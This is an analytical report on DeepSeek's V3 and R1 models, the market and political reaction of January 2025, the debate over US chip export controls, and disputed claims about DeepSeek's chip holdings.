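V3 does look like a break from the trend when compared with Llama 3.1 405B. It used one-eleventh of the GPU-hours and came out only five months later, while a fourfold annual decline would have cut them by less than half in that time. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made this comparison when V3 came out and remarked that models of its quality were supposed to need clusters of around 16,000 chips. But part of the gap reflects Meta's caution, because it had chosen a dense design, which is simpler to train but costs much more. V3 would have surprised anyone who judged the state of the art by what companies published. Engineers at the leading US companies, which kept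 their methods and costs secret, had less reason to be surprised.

V3 was probably close to the trend for the best closed models and well ahead of anything other companies had publicly documented. Amodei thought the cost reduction was expected, but considered it new and geopolitically significant that the first company to demonstrate it was Chinese.

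## The market and political reaction of late January 2025

Engineers had discussed V3's low training cost since late December 2024, but most investors and politicians paid it little attention for a month. They reacted on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, when Nvidia lost more market value than any company on Wall Street had ever lost in a day. Almost no new technical information had come out over the weekend, but by then far more people had heard of DeepSeek, and some prominent people had told them how to interpret it.

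### The week before the sell-off

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. US stock exchanges were closed that day for a public holiday. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres. AI-related shares rallied sharply on Wednesday 22 January, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, although R1 had been available for two days. Meta raised its planned capital spending to $65 billion later that week.

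Anyone could test R1's quality, and by 24 January voters on Chatbot Arena had placed it level with o1. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. "I think the price points freaked people out," the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market?* (2025). The prices didn't show how much less R1 cost to run, since OpenAI's included a profit margin and DeepSeek might have been selling at a loss. But R1 was open-weight, so other companies could run it on rented chips and undercut any seller who charged much more than the rental.

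DeepSeek's phone app brought the story to people unfamiliar with model benchmarks. Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* that by 26 January it was the most downloaded app in Apple's store, just ahead of ChatGPT. The app had been available since early January, so its rise came from R1 and the publicity around it. Download rankings measure recent installations, so they are a good sign of public curiosity but poor evidence of a model's capability.

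Much of the commentary confused the cost figures. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1, "released in December", for less than $6 million, but that was the cost of V3's final training run. Fortune (2025) reported estimates that R1 had cost 3% to 5% as much to develop as OpenAI's newest reasoning model. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what its model had cost, but R1's price was 3.7% of o1-preview's, so the estimate may well have come from comparing prices.

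On 24 January the entrepreneur Neal Khosla called DeepSeek a Chinese state operation that was faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. He offered no evidence, and the computing power DeepSeek claimed to have used for V3 was plausible given the model's published size.

### Monday 27 January

The selling began in Asia, where SoftBank fell 8.3%, and spread to Europe, where ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, fell 7%. In New York, Nvidia's share price dropped from $142.62 at Friday's close to $118.51, according to Athrappully (2025). This cut the company's market value by about $593 billion, more than twice the previous record loss, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. Broadcom and Marvell, two other chip designers, fell 17.4% and 19.1%.

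*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, gives the change in prices from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, a single day of trading.

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
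| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Taboga warns against reading these numbers as the effect of R1. He did not try to separate R1 from other news, including the quarterly results companies were publishing at the time, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than the recorded fall. He also based his dates on market commentary, which placed the reaction after the first adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. If his window had started before the Stargate rally, it would have counted the rally's gains against Monday's losses.

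Even so, R1 explains some of these moves much better than others. The S&P 500 can fall 1.5% for many reasons. Nvidia fell more than five times as much as the Nasdaq 100, and traders across the world gave DeepSeek as the reason. The losses were also concentrated in companies that sell computing power or the equipment for it. NBC DFW reported that Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which supply data centres, each lost at least 8.7%. Meta and Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, rose slightly, as one would expect if investors thought AI was about to become cheaper to build. The Chinese technology companies in Taboga's table gained little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors had concluded China was winning.

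Nvidia's shares quickly stopped falling. On Tuesday they were up nearly 6% in Frankfurt, according to Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025), while European technology shares kept falling.

### What investors concluded about chips

Nvidia's share price had risen because investors expected each new generation of AI to need far more computing power than the last. Those who took DeepSeek's figures at face value concluded that a company could build a leading model with about 2,000 second-rate chips, and that the planned data centres might be much larger than necessary. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek's method really was better, it could mean less demand for chips, power stations and large data centres.

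Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford University, described a different worry to Meyer. Investors might accept that the best model still needed ten times the spending, yet doubt that it was worth paying for if a "fast follower" could soon get most of the benefit for much less. He added that nobody knew whether this was true. Fast followers would mainly threaten companies that sell models, such as OpenAI, and would affect Nvidia only if those companies then cut their orders.

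Rasgon thought the reaction overblown, because DeepSeek had used techniques that everyone in the field was already trying. Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and pointed out that running such models for users takes large numbers of its chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

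The paradox holds only if demand grows enough. If each answer from a model takes a tenth of the chips it used to, total demand for chips rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. Nobody could have known in January 2025 whether that would happen, and Nvidia and Microsoft both had an interest in saying it would.

### Chip demand afterwards

Spending on AI did not fall. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it would make about $75 billion in capital investments that year, and Amazon about $100 billion, mostly for AI. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga.

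He also estimated use from the records of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to models from many companies.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of four leading US companies (trillion tokens) | Share of those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

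Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures fit that description, but they cannot show how much of the growth came from lower prices, because models also became more capable and developers used them for long tasks that consume many more tokens. Nvidia might have sold as many chips, or more, without DeepSeek. The figures do rule out the forecast that alarmed investors on 27 January, that cheaper models would soon shrink the market for chips.

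The fast follower Trager described has done better. The four US companies' closed models handled nearly 40 times as many tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026 as in January 2025, but their share fell by almost two-thirds, with nearly all of the drop in the last six months. OpenRouter's data probably exaggerates the shift because its customers can switch models easily. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, rival Chinese model developers, rather than chipmakers, had the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison.

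### The "Sputnik moment"

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape who now runs a venture capital firm, posted on Sunday 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had shocked Americans into a space race. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, went further and suggested that China might be about to overtake the United States.

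Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik described American surprise better than it described the two countries' positions. R1 and its test scores were public, so he had good evidence that a Chinese company had come close to the best US reasoning model. But the Soviet Union had put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, while DeepSeek had followed OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor.

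The Sputnik comparison also carried a policy message. Andreessen had advised Trump on technology and had long warned that regulation would let China get ahead. His partner Alex Rampell, in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), recalled that Sputnik had led to a costly federal programme and then decades of American dominance in science. A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* (2026) described a Sputnik moment "that sputtered".

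DeepSeek's progress surprised Lennart Heim, by then a researcher at the think tank RAND. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a Chinese company had never before come so close in such a short time, and that he had once thought nobody could catch OpenAI.

### The "wake-up call"

Trump spoke to House Republicans at his golf resort near Miami at 5:33 p.m. on 27 January, after the US exchanges had closed. He said DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He said it could also be good, if the reports were accurate, because US companies might get the same result without spending billions. As evidence, he mentioned that he had "been reading about" a Chinese company with a faster and cheaper method, New India Abroad reported.

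In the same speech, Trump threatened tariffs on chips made in Taiwan. Trager saw a clear conflict with Stargate, which depended on Nvidia chips that TSMC makes there. On his first day in office, before anyone in Washington was talking about R1, Trump had also signed an order directing officials to find and close loopholes in the export controls.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the AI race would be very competitive and proved Trump right to cancel Joe Biden's AI safety rules. R1 was weak evidence for the second claim. OpenAI had built o1 while Biden's rules were in force, and Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations of its own.

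OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 "impressive" and promised to bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that it had announced in December.

### The first statements in Congress

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, predicted on 28 January that national security officials would be less pleased than Trump. Members of Congress bore him out the next day, when John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. They claimed that DeepSeek's model had made "extensive use" of Nvidia's H20 and asked the White House to consider restricting that chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). DeepSeek's own report on V3 named only the H800.

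Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to end all US collaboration with China on AI. WFIN's *DeepSeek fallout* called it one of the first bills in direct response to DeepSeek. Hawley argued that American money and data were strengthening an adversary, though DeepSeek's money came from a Chinese hedge fund.

Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, then wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. The Washington Post reported the letter on 3 February in *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025). The senators called DeepSeek "an export control failure" because it had needed H800s and possibly H100s. The H800 claim was sound, since DeepSeek had acknowledged using the chip, but selling it to China had been legal until October 2023. Within a week, two bipartisan letters had blamed DeepSeek's success on different chips. The Senate leaders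 of both parties made only general calls for the United States to stay ahead, according to FGS Global (2025).

### The reaction in China

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Liang Wenfeng was among a small group of guests whom Premier Li Qiang invited to comment on the government's annual work report.

Chinese diplomats, embassies and state media spent the following days promoting coverage of R1 and the idea that DeepSeek was challenging US dominance. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Graphika, a New York company that tracks influence campaigns, found their posts on X, Facebook and Instagram and on the Chinese services Weibo and Toutiao. The posts began days before the sell-off. This is good evidence that officials saw R1 as useful publicity, but Graphika's published findings do not establish that the posts influenced investors,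 who also had access to plenty of American commentary.

Gregory Allen of CSIS accepted that the innovation was real but called the timing of the release political, arguing that Beijing wanted to portray export controls as futile. He compared it to Huawei's launch of a new phone in 2023 during talks over the controls. The comparison makes a political motive plausible, but Allen gave no direct evidence that anyone in government had chosen the date.

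On 17 February Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang, Jack Ma of Alibaba and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei. Xi used the meeting mainly to reassure private companies after several years of tighter regulation. Some of the business leaders gave speeches, but Liang did not.

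## The argument over whether export controls had failed

By 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's record loss, people were citing DeepSeek's models to support opposite policies. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a commentary published that day by the Washington think tank Brookings, presented the models as an example of how the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Amodei wrote the same day, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the models made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

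Over the following months, critics repeatedly argued that the controls had failed, had pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient, or were building up China's own chip industry. Supporters replied that the controls had not yet had time to work, that efficient training made chips more valuable, or that a chip shortage would hurt most when Chinese companies tried to serve many users and train larger models. Several of these claims can be true at once.

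### A restricted company nearly matched o1

The simplest case against the controls is that Washington restricted chip sales to keep Chinese companies from building leading AI models, and DeepSeek came close to o1 anyway, so the policy failed. The Wire China's *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions* (2025) described a revived debate about this on 26 January, a day before the sell-off. Brookings said the point held if DeepSeek's claims about its training costs were accurate. In April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepted that the controls limited Chinese computing power but stressed that they "did not stop DeepSeek".

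Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that "all in all, the export control was a failure", according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He cited Nvidia's loss of market share to Chinese chipmakers, not R1's test scores.

Some supporters of the controls disputed how close DeepSeek had come. Amodei said V3 performed close to US models that were seven to ten months older. *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to the House science committee that April, compared DeepSeek's January models with the best US models of summer 2024. That comparison understates R1's performance, which roughly matched o1's in some subjects. The report attached to the testimony counts o1 as a mid-2024 model, although OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September.

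Their better reply concerned the aim of the policy. Ball wrote that the controls were always unlikely to stop a single Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score. Amodei did not think they were meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips, roughly one in 390 of the 790,000 A800s and H800s that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts in China from before the 2023 ban.

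The officials behind the 2022 rule seem to have expected more from it, though. Government sources told Allen that officials had assumed Chinese customers would be limited to the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. By that standard the 2022 rule failed, and Allen accepted that the charge had "some merit". R1 came too early to show whether the stricter 2023 rule had also failed. The claim that it had would look wrong if Chinese labs fell steadily further behind as their legally bought chips aged and training runs grew.

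### The H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Because AI chips stay useful for years, a model trained in late 2024 reflected the 2022 export rule and could not show whether the 2023 rule worked. Heim and Ashley Lin made this case in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* on 5 February 2025. They argued that if the government had banned H800 sales sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the far weaker H20.

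Allen explained that the gap arose because officials assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a chip that fell just under the limits. But Nvidia builds its chips with spare parts and tiny electrical fuses, so it can switch off a faulty section and still sell the rest. It turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their links. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month, according to RAND, and Allen's sources told him the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The department did not revise the controls until October 2023. Until then, the cut-down chips were good enough that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle the originals.

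The 2023 rule did not end Nvidia's chip sales to China. Chinese companies bought much slower chips than before but spent more on them. Allen's report, which lists Nvidia's revenue by the customer's billing address, shows about $9.3 billion from China and Hong Kong in the four quarters after the first rule and $13.5 billion in the four quarters after the second. Those totals include products that have little to do with AI, but Brookings' *Ball game's over* puts Nvidia's income from the H20 in 2024 alone at $12–15 billion.

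The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) predicted that the effect of the controls would grow over time. Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Chinese companies could make up for older chips for a while through clever engineering or by paying for extra electricity, but their stockpiles would age and need replacing.

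The argument that export controls take time to work can't be tested without a date. The foundation says a new chip generation takes two to three years to develop and reach customers, so counting from October 2023, the test would come at about the end of 2026. If a Chinese model equalled the best US ones by then, that would count heavily against the argument, provided its developer had trained it on Chinese chips or on chips that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. If the developer had used smuggled or rented chips instead, the success would point to weak enforcement or a gap in coverage, and the performance limits might still be sound.

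For V3, the evidence favours DeepSeek's account. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (University of Virginia, 2025) reports no technical evidence of evasion and calculates that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s. It also warns that nobody can yet reliably tell from a finished model which chips its developer used.

### Scarcity as a spur to efficiency

Brookings argued that the controls were ineffective and had even strengthened the Chinese companies Washington meant to hold back. It reasoned that engineers with abundant chips feel little pressure to use them well, and that Chinese engineers responded to the restrictions by developing more efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argued that "the US has inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. The University of Virginia researchers also thought that strict controls on a narrow set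 of products could push a rival towards innovations that erode the US advantage.

Part of this is right. DeepSeek did adapt its training to the H800's slower links, and Allen agreed that Chinese companies worked on such savings because the controls made them the most attractive line of research. But for the policy to have backfired, the gain in efficiency must exceed the loss of hardware:

effective computing power = hardware × efficiency

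If the controls halved DeepSeek's hardware, its engineers would have had to double their efficiency to make up for the loss, on top of any improvement they would have made anyway. DeepSeek also published its methods, so US companies could use them on far more hardware than DeepSeek had.

Allen doubted that the extra gain was large. Every leading lab had strong financial reasons to seek efficiency, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with fast computing for its trading before any chip controls existed. RAND pointed out that US companies were also building small, cheap models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

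A shortage of chips also makes research harder, because developers test many ideas that fail for each one that works. RAND argued that if scarcity produced better ideas, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field, not companies that had spent more than $500 million on chips. Two of R1's main techniques, the mixture-of-experts design and long reasoning, had appeared earlier at Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips.

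Allen also noted that chips Nvidia could not sell in China went to other buyers, usually American ones, because TSMC could not make enough to satisfy Nvidia's customers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take more of their money. Chinese efficiency gains would also have to outweigh this transfer of hardware.

Liang Wenfeng named the embargo as his company's main problem, so he evidently disagreed with the argument's literal implication that Washington could have slowed DeepSeek by selling it more chips.

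The argument that a chip shortage drove DeepSeek's efficiency gains would fail if US labs made the same gains at about the same time without a shortage. V3's cost was roughly on trend, which suggests that they did. But US labs keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that Chinese labs lead in some techniques.

### Efficiency and the value of a chip

Amodei argued that a model's ability rises smoothly with the amount spent on training it. As an illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, $5 million buys what $10 million used to. But because better models are so valuable, he argued, developers spend as much as before, or more, and train a smarter model. He concluded that chips remain the limit on progress and that controls on them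 matter more than ever.

On a curve that fits his figures, doubling efficiency adds about six points at every level of spending.

| Spent on training | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | 26% |
| $10 million | 40% | 46% |
| $100 million | 60% | 66% |

A company that spends ten times as much as its rival is 20 points ahead both before and after training gets cheaper. The controls therefore matter more than before only if each step up in ability is worth more than the last.

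Amodei believes that it is. He expected models "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building them would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that if China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have such models, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models for a time. They might then use the models to develop better ones and make a temporary lead last. He thought smugglers could hide a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide one worth $100 billion.

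The Foundation for American Innovation compared chips to oil, arguing that large oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same fuel. Li Guojie, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, also rejected the idea that DeepSeek had made computing power unimportant. Allen quotes him as calling computing power "a necessary condition" for solving AI problems. Li's view on this technical point is useful evidence because he had no reason to defend US policy.

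Amodei repeated an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. He inferred that the company was not much more constrained than US companies, and argued that its ability to build R1 therefore did not show that the controls had failed. He also took the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. But if the company was barely constrained in January 2025, the controls had not yet had much effect on it, and his case for them depends on later years.

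Amodei also had a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needs the same scarce chips that Chinese companies want, so it stands to gain from tight controls. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has pointed out that arguments for outpacing China in computing power have "significant business upside" for AI companies. That does not make Amodei wrong, and Allen and Heim, who sell no models, reached similar conclusions. Allen is not fully independent, though, because he quotes Amodei for the claim that developers reinvest their savings. Companies' spending plans are better evidence for that claim. According to Allen, the four largest buyers of data-centre equipment planned to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, itself a record year.

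Amodei made two testable predictions. He expected the biggest spenders to pull away soon in reasoning models, and the gap in size between US and Chinese clusters to grow greatly with the next generation of chips. The first prediction has not held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek put its new model, V4, three to six months behind the best US models, though US officials alleged that it had trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips.

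### Serving users and training larger models

Ball thought too much of the debate was about building one model. A country gains economic and military benefits by running models for millions or billions of people, and each answer takes computing power. He therefore described the controls as an attempt to deny China an AI computing ecosystem. On this argument, a company can train one good model on 2,000 chips and still lack the hardware to offer it widely or to train a much larger successor.

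This view gained some support after R1's release, when DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a chip shortage far more likely. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users at the time. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, said a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive.

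However, the same article cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle. It suggests that state-owned companies built many data centres and ran them badly. If so, removing the controls would not have solved the whole problem. The outages are also weak evidence of a national shortage, because a sudden rush of users can overwhelm any young company.

A more basic problem with this argument was that US rules in January 2025 still let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, so the controls were loosest where the argument expected them to hurt most. RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation and Amodei all wanted Washington to restrict the H20, so their case was partly for controls that did not yet exist. RAND also criticized the delay in controlling high-bandwidth memory. Reports of the plan appeared in July 2024 and the rule followed in December, which gave Chinese companies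 months to stockpile.

Open-weight models also weaken the argument because other companies can run them on chips outside China, as they did with R1. Allen reports that the price of renting H100s from Amazon rose sharply as customers set up DeepSeek's models. In 2026, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations made the related point about V4 that a cheap, freely available model can spread widely without being the best. DeepSeek earns nothing directly when someone else runs its model, but its influence doesn't depend on how many chips it owns.

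Whether export controls will constrain larger models depends on how quickly training runs grow. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign clouds. Harithas cautioned against reading too much into these totals, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to compete. He thought it could already assemble 100,000, the size of the largest US training clusters. GPT-4 had used about 25,000. But if a leading model needs millions by 2030, as some experts expect, he thought a mix of smuggled, cut-down and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

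There would be strong evidence against the argument that export controls had not failed if a Chinese company served a leading model to hundreds of millions of people without rationing, using only chips the rules allowed. The same would be true if training runs stopped growing, because China could then catch up with a fixed target. The evidence on rationing still favours the argument, since DeepSeek admitted in April 2026 that it lacked the chips to offer its largest V4 model to most customers.

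### China's own chip industry

Huang argued that the controls would strengthen China's chip industry in the long run. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's chips would buy second-best Chinese ones, and their money, together with government support, would help Chinese chipmakers improve until China had an industry that Washington could not restrict. "The local companies are very, very talented and very determined," he said in Taipei, and he put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 50%, down from almost 95% four years earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was saying the share had fallen to zero and Nvidia was "100% out of China". The economist Eichengreen (2025) also regarded faster Chinese development as a more serious threat than China's retaliation against US companies.

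Market share is a misleading measure here because Nvidia lost share while its sales grew. By Allen's figures, its billings to customers in China and Hong Kong rose about fourfold, from $1.4 billion in the quarter that ended in May 2021 to $5.5 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Its share fell because the market grew much faster than its sales.

Nvidia had lobbied against the controls, and Huang expected China's AI market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Nvidia had just written down $5.5 billion of inventory after the government began to require licences for its China chips. Huang knew the Chinese market better than most officials did, but his policy advice matched his company's interest, as Amodei's did.

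The main reply is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to semiconductors for 2014 to 2030. Allen dates SMIC's first 7-nanometre production to July 2021, more than a year before the October 2022 rule. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that permanent Chinese dependence on Western chips had never been realistic. On this view, the controls sped up an existing plan, and the open question is by how much.

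A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips, but a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can supply to them.

AI Frontiers argues that without US pressure on the Dutch government, SMIC would have received its first extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking machine in 2019 and probably many more later, and could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had reportedly imported about a million of Nvidia's cut-down chips legally the year before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

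Huang's argument is therefore much stronger against banning chips than against banning chipmaking machines. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huang also thought it was a mistake not to have Chinese AI researchers, who he estimated were half of the world's total, building on American technology. Allen shared some of this concern. He thought open-source programmers' enthusiasm for DeepSeek might help Huawei improve CANN, its rival to CUDA, though he expected DeepSeek to need several years to move all its work to CANN.

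Huang would be wrong if Chinese chipmakers still could not supply their own market in quantity several years after losing most of their American competition. He would look right if they met Chinese demand and also won customers abroad on price and quality. In mid-2025 there was little sign that they were winning customers abroad. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it.

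### China without the controls

All six arguments about whether the controls slowed China, sped it up or made no difference depend on comparing the real China with one that could buy any chip it wanted from 2022 onwards, which nobody can do.

Allen criticised the backfire argument for ignoring this question. He noted that before the controls, Chinese companies were already ahead in AI patents, close behind in highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres. He concluded that without the controls China might by then have been ahead of the United States. That is plausible but no easier to test than the backfire argument.

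The Foundation for American Innovation's scenario of tens of millions of advanced chips "suddenly" crossing the border if Washington lifted the controls is not credible. CSIS projected that the United States would have only 14.3 million AI chips of all kinds at the end of 2025, and Nvidia could not meet existing demand.

Without that comparison, people drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Some took R1's quality as evidence that the controls had failed, and others as evidence that the United States needed stronger ones. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links could likewise show that restrictions inspire invention, or that they create obstacles engineers have to work around. CSIS observed that, without an agreed measure of success, analysts praise the controls one moment and condemn them the next.

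R1 does little to show whether the controls were working slowly or were useless. In either case, DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s that Nvidia had sold legally. R1 does count against a stronger claim, which Ball attributes to some observers, that two and a half years of controls would leave Chinese companies far behind.

It is sometimes possible to reconstruct a small part of what would have happened without export controls. The best example is the blocked 2019 sale to SMIC, because AI Frontiers can identify the machine that SMIC did not receive. The claim that SMIC would otherwise have become the world's second-largest producer is more speculative, since it depends on years of investment that never happened. The AI Frontiers article also concluded in July 2025 that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models, though they might have limited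 how widely companies could offer them.

A before-and-after comparison is not available either, because Epoch AI's record of the lag between leading US and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first rule had taken effect. A steady lag could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they offset Chinese progress that would otherwise have closed the gap.

By 2026 some of the disagreement had shifted. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which is critical of the controls, found that people now asked how long the controls could delay China, rather than whether they could contain it. Rasser likewise told The Cipher Brief that the controls give the United States time, and that their value depends on how it uses that time. This is a more modest claim than many made in 2022 and 2025, but it is hard to test unless someone specifies how much time the controls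 provide.

Writing about V4 in April 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations credited the controls with helping to produce a US lead of about seven months and blamed loopholes for keeping it that short. He could have taken a weak Chinese model as evidence that the controls worked and a strong one as evidence of the loopholes, so V4 could hardly have changed his mind. But he also predicted that fully closing the loopholes would let the United States build a lead "measured in years, not months". That prediction would be wrong if Washington closed them and the lead stayed at seven months.

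## Claims about DeepSeek's undeclared chips and copying from US models

Both sides of the argument over export controls mostly accepted DeepSeek's own account of how it made V3 and R1, but others disputed it. Some claimed that DeepSeek had far more chips than the 2,048 H800s it declared for V3, including chips that US law barred it from buying. Others claimed that it had trained its models on the outputs of American ones. Either claim, if true, would make R1 less impressive as a cheap Chinese match for o1. Hidden chips would also mean that Washington had enforced its controls badly, while copying would mean that a Chinese company could benefit from American computing power without importing any chips.

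### Fifty thousand chips

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a US company that prepares training data for AI developers, told CNBC on 23 January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said DeepSeek could not talk about them because of the export controls. The Turing Institute's *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reported his claim a few days later, and also reported that others found DeepSeek's cost figures plausible.

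Wang gave no source. The number probably came from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who had written on social media in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. Hopper is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20. By late January at least three versions of the figure were circulating. Heim and Huang mentioned a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. On 31 January SemiAnalysis published a breakdown of its estimate and stressed that 50,000 Hopper chips did not mean 50,000 H100s.

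The table compares the three versions, using the TPP of each chip to add up raw computing power.

| Source | Chips | Total TPP (millions) | Chips Nvidia could not legally sell to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 50,000 H100s | 792 | All |
| Heim and Huang | 50,000 H800s | About 790 | None, if sold before October 2023 |
| SemiAnalysis | 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s | About 388 | The 10,000 H100s |

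SemiAnalysis also counted the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had bought before the controls, which brought its total to 60,000 chips and added about 50 million TPP. Even so, its estimate of DeepSeek's computing power was little more than half of Wang's. SemiAnalysis did not publish the evidence for its count, and it wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which could include rented chips. Heim and Huang pointed out that DeepSeek could use foreign cloud providers without limit, because export controls did not cover them.

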